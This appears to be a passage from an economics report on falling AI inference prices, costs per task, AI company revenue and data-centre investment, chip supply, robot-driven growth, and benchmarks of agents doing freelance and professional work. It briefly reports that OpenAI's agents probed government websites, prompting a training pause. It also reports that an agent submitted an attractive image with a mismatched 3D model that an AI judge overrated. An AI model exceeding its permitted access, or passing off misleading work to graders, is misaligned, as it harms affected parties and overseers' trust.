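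**Price of fixed performance.** Estimates show the price of a fixed level of performance falling much faster. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), a paper on AI agents and domestic value added, cites Stanford's AI Index on models that match GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test. Their price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year, and its results for other thresholds ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year.

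These figures measure price per token, so they don't account for newer models often generating far more tokens. Epoch AI later wrote that its series was not ideal evidence, for this reason and because developers may tune models to the benchmarks.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, deal with the first problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark, including all the tokens a model uses. They concentrate on models that no earlier model beats on both score and cost. For data from April 2024 to November 2025, they estimate how much cheaper the same score became each year:

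| Benchmark | Times cheaper per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 |

They summarise the trend as costs falling by a factor of five to ten each year. The software benchmark most resembles paid work, but its data are too limited to show that costs fell at all.

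A fivefold annual fall is much faster than Zhu's 40%, which is only a 1.7-fold fall. The estimates differ partly because Zhu averages over the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow its most efficient models. When they include all models, their estimate for science questions drops from 5.3 to 3.8 times a year. The estimates also cover different periods, and Zhu does not count changes in the number of tokens per task. A firm that always switches to the cheapest adequate model should probably expect a rate closer to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, at least for work that resembles the tests.

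The **price per completed task** is the price that matters most to an employer, and its trend is the least certain. Zhu calculates it at constant capability in three ways, over different months. Two show it rising, by 36% and 120% a year, and one shows it falling by 38% a year. All three intervals include zero, so even the direction is unknown. Zhu has also withdrawn the per-task result of an earlier version. The main problem is that Zhu only had data on how many tokens each model uses per task from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that the number was the same in every earlier month.

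Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI are more confident. Zhu cites their estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they neither confirm nor contradict it.

Token prices are a bad guide to the cost of a task. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents answer questions from an archive of scanned financial records. Google's Gemini 4 Argon costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, yet an average attempt costs $2.45 with Argon and $1.56 with Opus. Most of Argon's cost comes from about 900,000 tokens of newly read text per attempt, whereas Opus reads almost everything at the discounted rate for stored text. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has about the same token prices as Argon but costs only $0.62 per attempt.

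### The best systems get dearer

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as the price of any given level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of three to 18 each year. If the price of inference falls tenfold, but a better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new top score costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science questions, about half of the progress among the most cost-efficient models coincided with higher spending.

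Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), compares such costs with wages. He uses a chart from METR that shows how long a software task each agent can complete half of the time for a given amount of money. Dividing the cost by the time a person would need for the task gives an hourly rate:

| | On shorter tasks | Near the longest tasks it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
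| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

An agent can therefore cost 1/300 as much as an engineer on one task and three times as much on another. Ord infers that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising, and that practical use will fall further behind what agents can do in tests. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and the costs for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimates that could be several times too high.

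Epoch AI replied that the high cost is temporary, because all the models in the chart were among the best when they came out, and the same capabilities soon became cheaper. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later if costs fell tenfold a year. Epoch AI added that the fall could slow, since very small models may never become good general agents. Greenblatt (2026) argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that agents use more compute partly because they now do larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them.

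The length of the delay depends on which price series is right. At $350 an hour, o3 costs 2.9 times as much as the engineer. If that cost falls five- to tenfold a year, it will match the engineer's wage within six to eight months. At Zhu's rate of decline, 40% a year, it would take about two years. Ord is right that the longest tasks an agent can do are often uneconomic at first, but a delay of this size would keep growing only if the cost of new abilities rose faster than the cost of old ones fell.

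### Retries, checking and longer tasks

Ord's hourly rates are for attempts, and near an agent's limit half of those attempts fail. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) describes a simple correction, the *cost of pass*, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. METR also says that a full comparison should include every other cost, such as running experiments. For GDPval, a test based on real professional work, OpenAI's researchers combined the cost of the model with the cost of expert review and of having a person redo the work when the model's result was not good enough.

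Suppose a person who costs $60 an hour does a task in half an hour, for $30. An agent's attempt costs $1.50, takes the person five minutes to check and succeeds four times out of five. Each attempt costs $6.50 including the check, so each good result costs $8.13. If the agent's price fell by 90%, a good result would still cost $6.44. Halving the checking time at the original price would reduce the cost to $5. But if the agent succeeded only one time in five, a good result would cost $32.50, and the firm would do better to keep the person.

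Connecting the agent to the firm's records and procedures is mostly a one-off expense. A $50,000 project adds 50 cents per task if the firm has 100,000 such tasks and $50 if it has 1,000. Replacing people therefore saves money first in work that is frequent, short and easy to check. An attempt in *TreasuryQA Bench* costs the same as 19 to 74 seconds of the engineer's time, so even a brief check would cost more than the agent.

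A person who works twice as long costs twice as much, but an agent that works twice as long often costs more than twice as much. This is because agents repeatedly feed the same material into the model, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found for programming tasks. If an agent adds one page at every step and rereads all earlier pages, it reads 55 pages in 10 steps and 5,050 pages in 100. Discounts for stored text reduce the cost, and an agent can summarise earlier pages so that it has less to reread. The cost is also hard to predict, because the amount of text an agent uses varies widely between problems and even between runs of the same problem.

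Failures matter even more. Suppose an agent costs $10 for each hour of human work it attempts, a twelfth of the engineer's rate, and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour. If it starts again after each failure, the costs are:

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Engineer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $20 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 25% | $80 | $240 |
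| 4 hours | 6% | $640 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | $20,480 | $960 |

The agent is cheaper than a human for tasks of up to 3.6 hours. Cutting its price tenfold would extend this to 6.9 hours, and halving its hourly failure rate would extend it to 7.2. For long tasks, a modest gain in reliability can therefore help as much as several years of falling hardware prices.

The example overstates the loss from mistakes, because a firm can split a long task into parts and check each one, so that a mistake wastes an hour of work rather than a day. But it understates the loss on some tasks, which an agent will fail however often it tries. METR notes that where mistakes have very serious consequences, going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

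METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon" for open-ended work, where more effort keeps producing better results. This is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. Agents tend to do well on small budgets and then stop improving, while people keep making progress. METR's example is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. To compete, an agent would have to find such improvements for less than that, including the cost of its experiments. The Decoder points out that the study only measures agents working alone, although researchers mostly use AI as a tool. One engineer with an agent may be cheaper for a firm than two engineers or an agent alone.

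### Hanson's price assumption against the record

Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, and hardware has come close to that. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a paper on who gains access to AI as it gets cheaper, cites evidence that the performance per dollar of chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years, and that simpler number formats increased it by up to another factor of ten.

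Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which means they halve in about two years. But the title of the source they cite gives around 30% as the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which means costs fall by only 23% a year and halve every 2.6 years. At this slower pace, the economy in Hanson's main example would grow by 35% a year after machine workers arrive, instead of 45%.

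| Price | Time to halve |
|---|---|
| Computers, as Hanson assumed | 24 months |
| AI chips, for the same performance | 24 to 32 months |
| A token from the same model (Zhu) | About 10 years |
| A token at constant capability (Zhu) | 16 months |
| A fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4 to 5 months |
| A completed task at constant capability (Zhu) | Direction unknown |

Hanson assumes that machine workers get cheaper only as fast as computers do, but better software has recently cut the price of AI work much faster than that. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the price about threefold each year, after removing the effects of hardware and competition. If that continued after AI reached human level, the cost of machine labour would fall far faster than Hanson assumed. It might not, because some of the gains so far came from shrinking models that were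 larger than they needed to be.

### When prices differ from costs

A firm deciding today whether to replace a worker with AI needs to know only the AI's price. Forecasters also need to know the cost of production, which may be very different. Zhu warns that developers may sell below cost or set prices for strategic reasons, and that large customers get discounts that don't appear in public records.

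Prices for models that anyone can download and run give a partial check on how fast production costs are falling, because competing providers can't charge much more than they spend on computing. On competition mathematics, the price of reaching a fixed score fell 4.7-fold a year for these open models and 11.7-fold a year for all models. Some of the faster fall may come from shrinking profit margins, which would eventually stop. But the uncertainty intervals for the two estimates overlap, so the difference may not be real.

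Chip scarcity, however, can keep the price of machine labour high. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, and human-level AI could make the shortage far worse. If a chip that costs $2.28 an hour to own and run could do the work of 1.6 engineers who each earn $120 an hour, employers would pay up to $192 an hour for it. Its rental price would stay close to $192 as long as there were too few chips to replace all the engineers. Machine labour would then be hardly cheaper than human labour, even though it cost very little to produce. The price would come down as manufacturers made more chips or as the engineers' wages fell.

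Current prices also cover only the parts of a job that AI can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer can buy either model's work at a known hourly price but cannot yet use it to replace such an employee.

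## Investment records: who pays for more AI, and how fast it can be built

Economic feedback needs customers who pay for AI, investors who turn the money into compute, and suppliers who can deliver it. Company accounts now include figures for all three, especially since October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share sale.

### What AI earns

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion from July to September 2026:

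| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

*From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) reports revenue figures that Anthropic itself published. OpenAI's figures are less certain. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the revenue figure to an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, and *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes the loss figure to a similar source. If these figures are right, OpenAI spent a little over two dollars for every dollar it earned, and Anthropic spent about $1.03.

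The two companies also count revenue differently. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic includes the fee in its revenue and records it as a cost. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase equal to about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue for those months.

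Newspapers often quote annualised revenue instead, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that OpenAI's figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a change in accounting. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, which meant sales had not grown for two months and were nearly 20% below the company's plans. Neither figure comes from published accounts.

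### Who pays for the compute

Most of the spending on data centres appears in the accounts of other companies. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier. In January, they planned to spend a total of at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October that had risen to $720–740 billion.

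Until recently these companies could easily pay for this out of their own earnings. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) compares the first nine months of each year:

| Four companies, January–September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $402 billion | $498 billion |
| Capital spending | $257 billion | $497 billion |
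| Left over | $144 billion | $1 billion |

Spending almost doubled while the cash coming in rose by a quarter. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Only Microsoft still had cash left over in the third quarter. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in, as Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports from the Financial Times.

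Further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the large data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they would have for it. Shareholders may object before then. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, with Alphabet accounting for more than half of the loss.

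Lenders also pay for chips without lending to an AI developer. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. According to Hindustan Times, the first such deal raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia each invested $10 billion. All seven companies sell chips or cloud services, so some of this money may come back to them. If Google pays $10 billion for shares and Anthropic spends it renting Google's chips, Google reports $10 billion more in cloud revenue, although nobody outside the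 two companies has bought anything. OpenAI also pays one of its investors. It reportedly had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors.

However, circular deals do not explain Anthropic's growth so far. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by June 2026 the company had raised $141 billion in total and still held almost $132 billion. Customers had therefore paid for nearly everything it had spent. The new money is for compute that Anthropic has ordered but not yet received.

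### How far revenue falls short of investment

Anthropic and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $27 billion is about an eighth of the $210 billion that the four big companies invested. This comparison overstates the shortfall because the revenue covers only three months, while chips last several years and buildings last longer. The $210 billion also includes Amazon's warehouses and the computers behind Google's search engine. The four companies also earn money from AI themselves, through advertising, office software and cloud services.

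Adding their cloud revenue to that of the AI developers would count some money twice, though. When a bank pays Anthropic for Claude and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, the same dollar appears in both Anthropic's and Amazon's revenue.

A fairer test is to compare revenue with what the investment would have to earn each year. If all of the roughly $730 billion planned for 2026 were for AI and lasted five years, it would have to earn $146 billion a year just to recover the purchase price, before electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. Under Hanson's investment rule, which includes the value lost as newer chips get cheaper, the investment would have to earn about $300 billion in the first year alone. Revenue is well short of what would justify the spending, but one or two more years of growth like 2026's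 could close the gap on this year's purchases. By then there would be another year's purchases to pay for, possibly more than $1 trillion.

### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and the delay slows the feedback loop in which profits from compute buy more compute. Suppose every dollar of working compute earns a dollar of profit a year, and the owner spends all of it on more compute. The stock would grow 2.7-fold a year if new compute arrived immediately, but only 1.7-fold if it arrived 15 months after payment.

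A developer can avoid most of this delay by borrowing or selling shares, which lets it order compute with money it has not yet earned. It then has to guess how fast demand will grow. Suppose its revenue is $10 billion this year, and it expects ten times as much next year and commits to $60 billion of compute. If revenue grows only fivefold, it will have $50 billion and can't pay the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a company like his would go bankrupt if it bought compute expecting tenfold growth and grew only fivefold.

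Estimates of what Anthropic has promised to pay vary because the prospectus doesn't give a total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the deals and gets about $800 billion up to 2036. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, of which Anthropic would owe about 80% whether or not it used the compute. The higher total includes maximum amounts and deals that Anthropic can cancel, such as its rental of up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which it can end at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

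Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic could cover the difference for several years from its savings and the share sale, but if revenue stopped growing, it would eventually run out of money. Economic feedback can thus reverse. If a developer overestimates demand, it has to stop ordering, which leaves its suppliers with factories and data centres built for orders that do not come.

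### More copies, cheaper copies or abler systems

A developer can use its compute to serve more customers now, or to develop systems that are cheaper to run or more capable. Anthropic's accounts show how it divided its compute:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
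| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

The last two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic does not publish how the amount in the last row is split between training new models and experiments.

Running more copies of its models explains only a small part of Anthropic's revenue growth. The company spent 2.3 times as much on serving customers, but each of those dollars brought in six times as much revenue. Newer models may be cheaper to run, customers may pay more for more capable ones, and chips that sat idle in 2025 may now be in use. The accounts don't show how much each contributed to the sixfold rise, but the first two depend on research that Anthropic had already paid for.

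In 2026 each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 of revenue, of which it kept about $4.50 after paying for computing, partners' fees and marketing. It had more demand than it could serve, so it could have made more money that year by moving chips from research to customers, but it kept two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use. Anthropic evidently expects a dollar spent on research to be worth several dollars of later profit. The profit it gave up is hard to calculate exactly, because it might have had to lower prices to attract more customers, and some of the research compute runs Claude for its own staff.

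Cheaper copies raise a developer's revenue only if customers buy enough extra work to make up for the lower price. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If customers pay 40% less per task, they have to buy 67% more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. A developer short of chips has another reason to make its models cheaper to run, because the same chips can then serve more of the customers it has been turning away.

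The profit from a more capable system depends on how long it stays ahead. Suppose a developer could earn $4 million by renting out some chips, or could use them to train a better model that earns an extra $1 million a month until a rival matches it. Training earns more than renting only if the lead lasts more than four months. Models that anyone can download make it harder to profit from training, because any firm with chips can sell access to them without paying for the research.

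AI companies seem to hold their leads only briefly. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. OpenAI's growth picked up in the same months, after it released competitive models and cut its prices. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slowdown mainly to models that had fallen behind, though he also mentions the usual summer lull. He expected Opus 5.5 to restore Anthropic's lead. One quarter is weak evidence, but it is consistent with customers switching to whichever model is best at the time.

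This competition pushes developers to do research even when it earns little for the industry as a whole. If every developer spends $6 billion on research and their models end up equally good, they have to compete on price, and most of the benefit goes to customers. A developer that stopped doing research would lose those customers. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If intelligence feedback stays weak, this research would still produce better models, but each improvement would cost more than the last.

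### Ordinary work or research

Developers also have to decide what kind of work their systems should be good at. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that there is more money in automating ordinary jobs than in automating research. They say research contributes less to growth than people think, and the firms doing it capture only part of what it contributes. They disagree with the heads of several AI companies, who have predicted that AI's main benefit will come from automated science.

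From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year. By official estimates, privately funded research contributed 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett double that figure to include public research, which brings research's share to about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from workers having more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and practical experience.

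In the US, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%, and they estimate that 10% more research raises it by about 1.2%. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on researchers. A machine that could do any job would therefore create most of its value outside research.

These figures support their conclusion about total value, but they also suggest that while machine workers are scarce, society would gain four times as much from using them in research as in ordinary work. Hiring 10% more researchers would cost a twentieth as much as hiring 10% more workers of all kinds, and would raise output by 1.2%. Spending the same money on ordinary workers would raise it by 0.3%. The true gap is probably smaller, because researchers also need equipment. But a company that rents out machine workers earns only what its customers will pay, and much of the benefit of research goes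 to people who never pay for it. Profit therefore favours ordinary work even where research would be more useful.

Erdil and Barnett also consider that official figures may understate the effect of research. If all improvement in technology comes from research, as one well-known paper assumes, 10% more research spending raises output by about 3%, which is still only half the effect of labour. They still think technology matters, because they expect a larger economy to improve its technology through experience and better infrastructure, and growth to accelerate as a result. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the argument would be very important if true, because so many people expect automated research to come first and an industrial boom to follow.

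Their second argument is that research is hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, operating instruments or running long projects. They conclude that AI able to do all of this could already do most other jobs. The argument is more convincing for biology than for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. It has also become weaker since they wrote it, because AI agents have learned to operate software.

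Anthropic's sales have so far matched the prediction about profits. Much of its growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year on Claude, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. The company uses most of its compute for research, which it funds by selling Claude for ordinary work.

### Chips, buildings and power

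With so much money available, the supply of equipment often limits how fast AI companies can expand. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than its compute could provide. When it runs short, it rents extra capacity at a higher price. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports. Anthropic has already reserved $125–150 billion of Google's AI chips that will arrive only between 2028 and 2031.

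*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that AI chip production has been doubling roughly every year, while the leading AI companies have been increasing their compute three- to fourfold a year. Better chip designs also add to compute, but these companies can grow faster than the total supply only by taking a larger share of it, which has to end at some point. If production kept doubling and each chip became 30% better every year, total compute would grow 2.6-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured. For total compute to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to build chip factories faster than it does now.

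More money can also pay for better chips. 80,000 Hours reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. These figures imply that computing power doubled about five times, a factor of nearly 30, for each doubling of investment, though 80,000 Hours puts the gain at only fivefold. Spending 18 times as much over two years instead of 40 would not bring a million-fold gain, because engineers often had to wait for one generation of chips before they could design the next.

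Data centres need power as well as chips. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users of electricity. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need and to bring new power stations into operation. It has not yet worked out how to do the same for the data centres it rents. Such promises remove one objection to new connections, but somebody still has to build the lines and power stations.

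Developers also held back some training in 2026 for safety reasons, which economic models based on profit leave out. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Anthropic supports a slower pace for the whole industry but, in thezvi's interpretation, will not slow down alone.

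### Robots that build robots

If AI can do only office work, reinvesting its earnings in more chips eventually stops being profitable. 80,000 Hours imagines a world in which everyone already has a hundred experts checking every small decision, so one more chip would earn less than it cost to make. Robots would remove that limit because they could also build chip factories, power stations and other robots.

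The article suggests that robots could become numerous quickly. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and if they switched to robots, as American car factories switched to aircraft in the Second World War, they might make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. If the robots worked day and night, one year's production at the upper estimate would supply more hours of work than all the world's employed people. At the lower estimate, matching those hours would take about eight years of production. But a car factory is only the last step in a long chain of suppliers, and a robot needs far more motors, sensors and fine gears than a car does. The estimate shows that there is enough heavy industry to assemble the robots, but not whether there would be enough parts.

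After this first batch, growth depends on how quickly robots can reproduce the whole economy that makes them, including mines, factories and power stations. If machines did all the work and 5% of capital wore out each year, the economy would double in the following times, where 40 cents is today's US figure:

| Share of output reinvested | 40 cents per dollar of capital | 80 cents | $1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
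| 20% | 23 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 100% | 2.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Machines that run around the clock could produce more with the same buildings and equipment, so a move from the first column to the second is plausible without any new technology. Doubling every year or so would also require the owners to reinvest more than half of their output. Even at China's peak growth rate, an economy takes five years to double, and China was copying technology that other countries already had.

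Forethought, the Oxford research institute where Tom Davidson works, has studied how far such an "industrial explosion" could go. According to 80,000 Hours, Forethought expects energy to run short before raw materials do. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered robots about as efficient as the human body, it could support 100 trillion of them. That much sunlight is more than 400 times the energy people use today, so energy use could double eight or nine times before reaching this limit. The article uses fruit flies, which copy their whole bodies in about a week, as a guide to the fastest possible speed. Flies show that very fast copying is physically possible, but they grow on ready-made food, while a robot economy would have to refine silicon and build a power grid.

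80,000 Hours argues that most objections to explosive growth are really doubts about whether such robots are possible. This is true of Jones and Tonetti's weak-link argument, which assumes that some tasks will still need people. But other objections apply even if the robots work perfectly. Their owners may prefer to spend their profits instead of reinvesting them, there may be too few buyers, governments may refuse permission to build, and the supply of land is fixed. These would slow growth by different amounts, and only land is a permanent limit. 80,000 Hours expects the slower kind of transition, driven by chips and robots instead of self-improving software, to take 5 to 20 years.

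### What a chip might earn later

The case for investing still more depends on how much a chip will earn once AI can do whole jobs. 80,000 Hours supposes that a chip that costs $2 an hour could then bring in $20 or even $200. Anthropic already came close to the lower figure in the first half of 2026, with AI that could not yet replace most employees. The company earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, or about $14 for every $2 of computing.

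That return reflects a shortage of chips as well as the AI's ability. Anthropic could sell everything its chips produced, and its rivals were short of chips too. Anthropic has warned investors that its profit margins may shrink when the capacity it has ordered arrives. Human-level AI would raise the return by being worth more to employers, but developers would also have far more AI to sell, which would lower the return. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined sales come to less than 1% of what US workers earn in a year, so there is no record yet of what customers would pay for a hundred times as much AI.

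## Experiments and field studies on replacing human work

Employers will buy far more AI only if it can do work they now pay people for. Researchers have tested this by giving AI agents projects that freelancers had already completed, by following programmers as they adopt new tools, and by searching payroll records for jobs that firms no longer fill.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, test AI agents on paid projects from the freelance platform Upwork. In one project, the agent must use a voice recording to produce a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. In another, it must turn a scanned plan, photos and measurements into a clean floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Scale AI, one of the test's two developers, reports on its results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, that the 240 projects took freelancers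 a median of 11.5 hours and cost an average of $633.

Human experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Three experts judge each project, and the majority decides. The best agent passed only 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. Most failures were amateurish or incomplete work. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score was more than six times as high:

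| | Share of projects passed | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

With only 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21% from sampling error alone. Larger budgets also explain part of the rise. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on each project, whereas Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and the other two new models up to $50. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every project, it would cost about $950 for each one it passed, more than the average freelancer charged.

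Agents passed long projects at least as often as short ones. Transcribing music is quick for a professional but still too hard for AI, while current models take minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours. METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete therefore do not apply to freelance work in general.

The 15.8% is probably already out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores on AutomationBench, another test of professional work: 17.4% for Fable 5, 31.4% for its successor Fable 5.1, and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published these figures to promote its own model, and the two tests contain different work, but a doubling within a few months suggests that newer models would also do better on freelance projects.

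### Why another test gives much higher scores

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own test of how well AI models do paid work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In 2025, the best models matched or beat these professionals nearly half the time, and newer models have since done so more than half the time.

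Both tests compare AI with a professional, yet in the same month the best agents scored nearly 50% on *GDPval* and 2.5% on the test of freelance projects. The kind of work probably explains most of the gap. *GDPval* consists mainly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce well. Many of the freelance projects require operating professional software for video, sound or 3D design.

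The grading also differs, because a client can prefer one report to another even if both need more work, whereas work passes the freelance test only if the client would accept it as finished. For 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models on *GDPval* tasks by comparing them with each other. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and fixes the scale by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1,866. By the usual Elo formula, its 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model means that it wins about 82% of comparisons between the two. The ratings do not measure how often Opus would beat an employee.

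Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. The researchers adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then applied it to two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that did not match it. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which is the kind of work agents are bad at.

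Even a perfect score on these tests would not mean that AI could replace the people who do such work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee also has to find out what the client wants, notice when the instructions are wrong and deal with the consequences months later. The freelance test leaves out projects that involve talking to clients, physical work or a long wait for results, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

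### More code, but few more products

Studies of programmers can follow AI's effect beyond a single task. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers without the tool in the same year were probably using another one privately.

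The tools were of three generations. The first suggests code as the developer types, the second edits code while the developer watches, and the third works alone on a whole assignment. The effect of adopting all three shrinks at each stage of production:

| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
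| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

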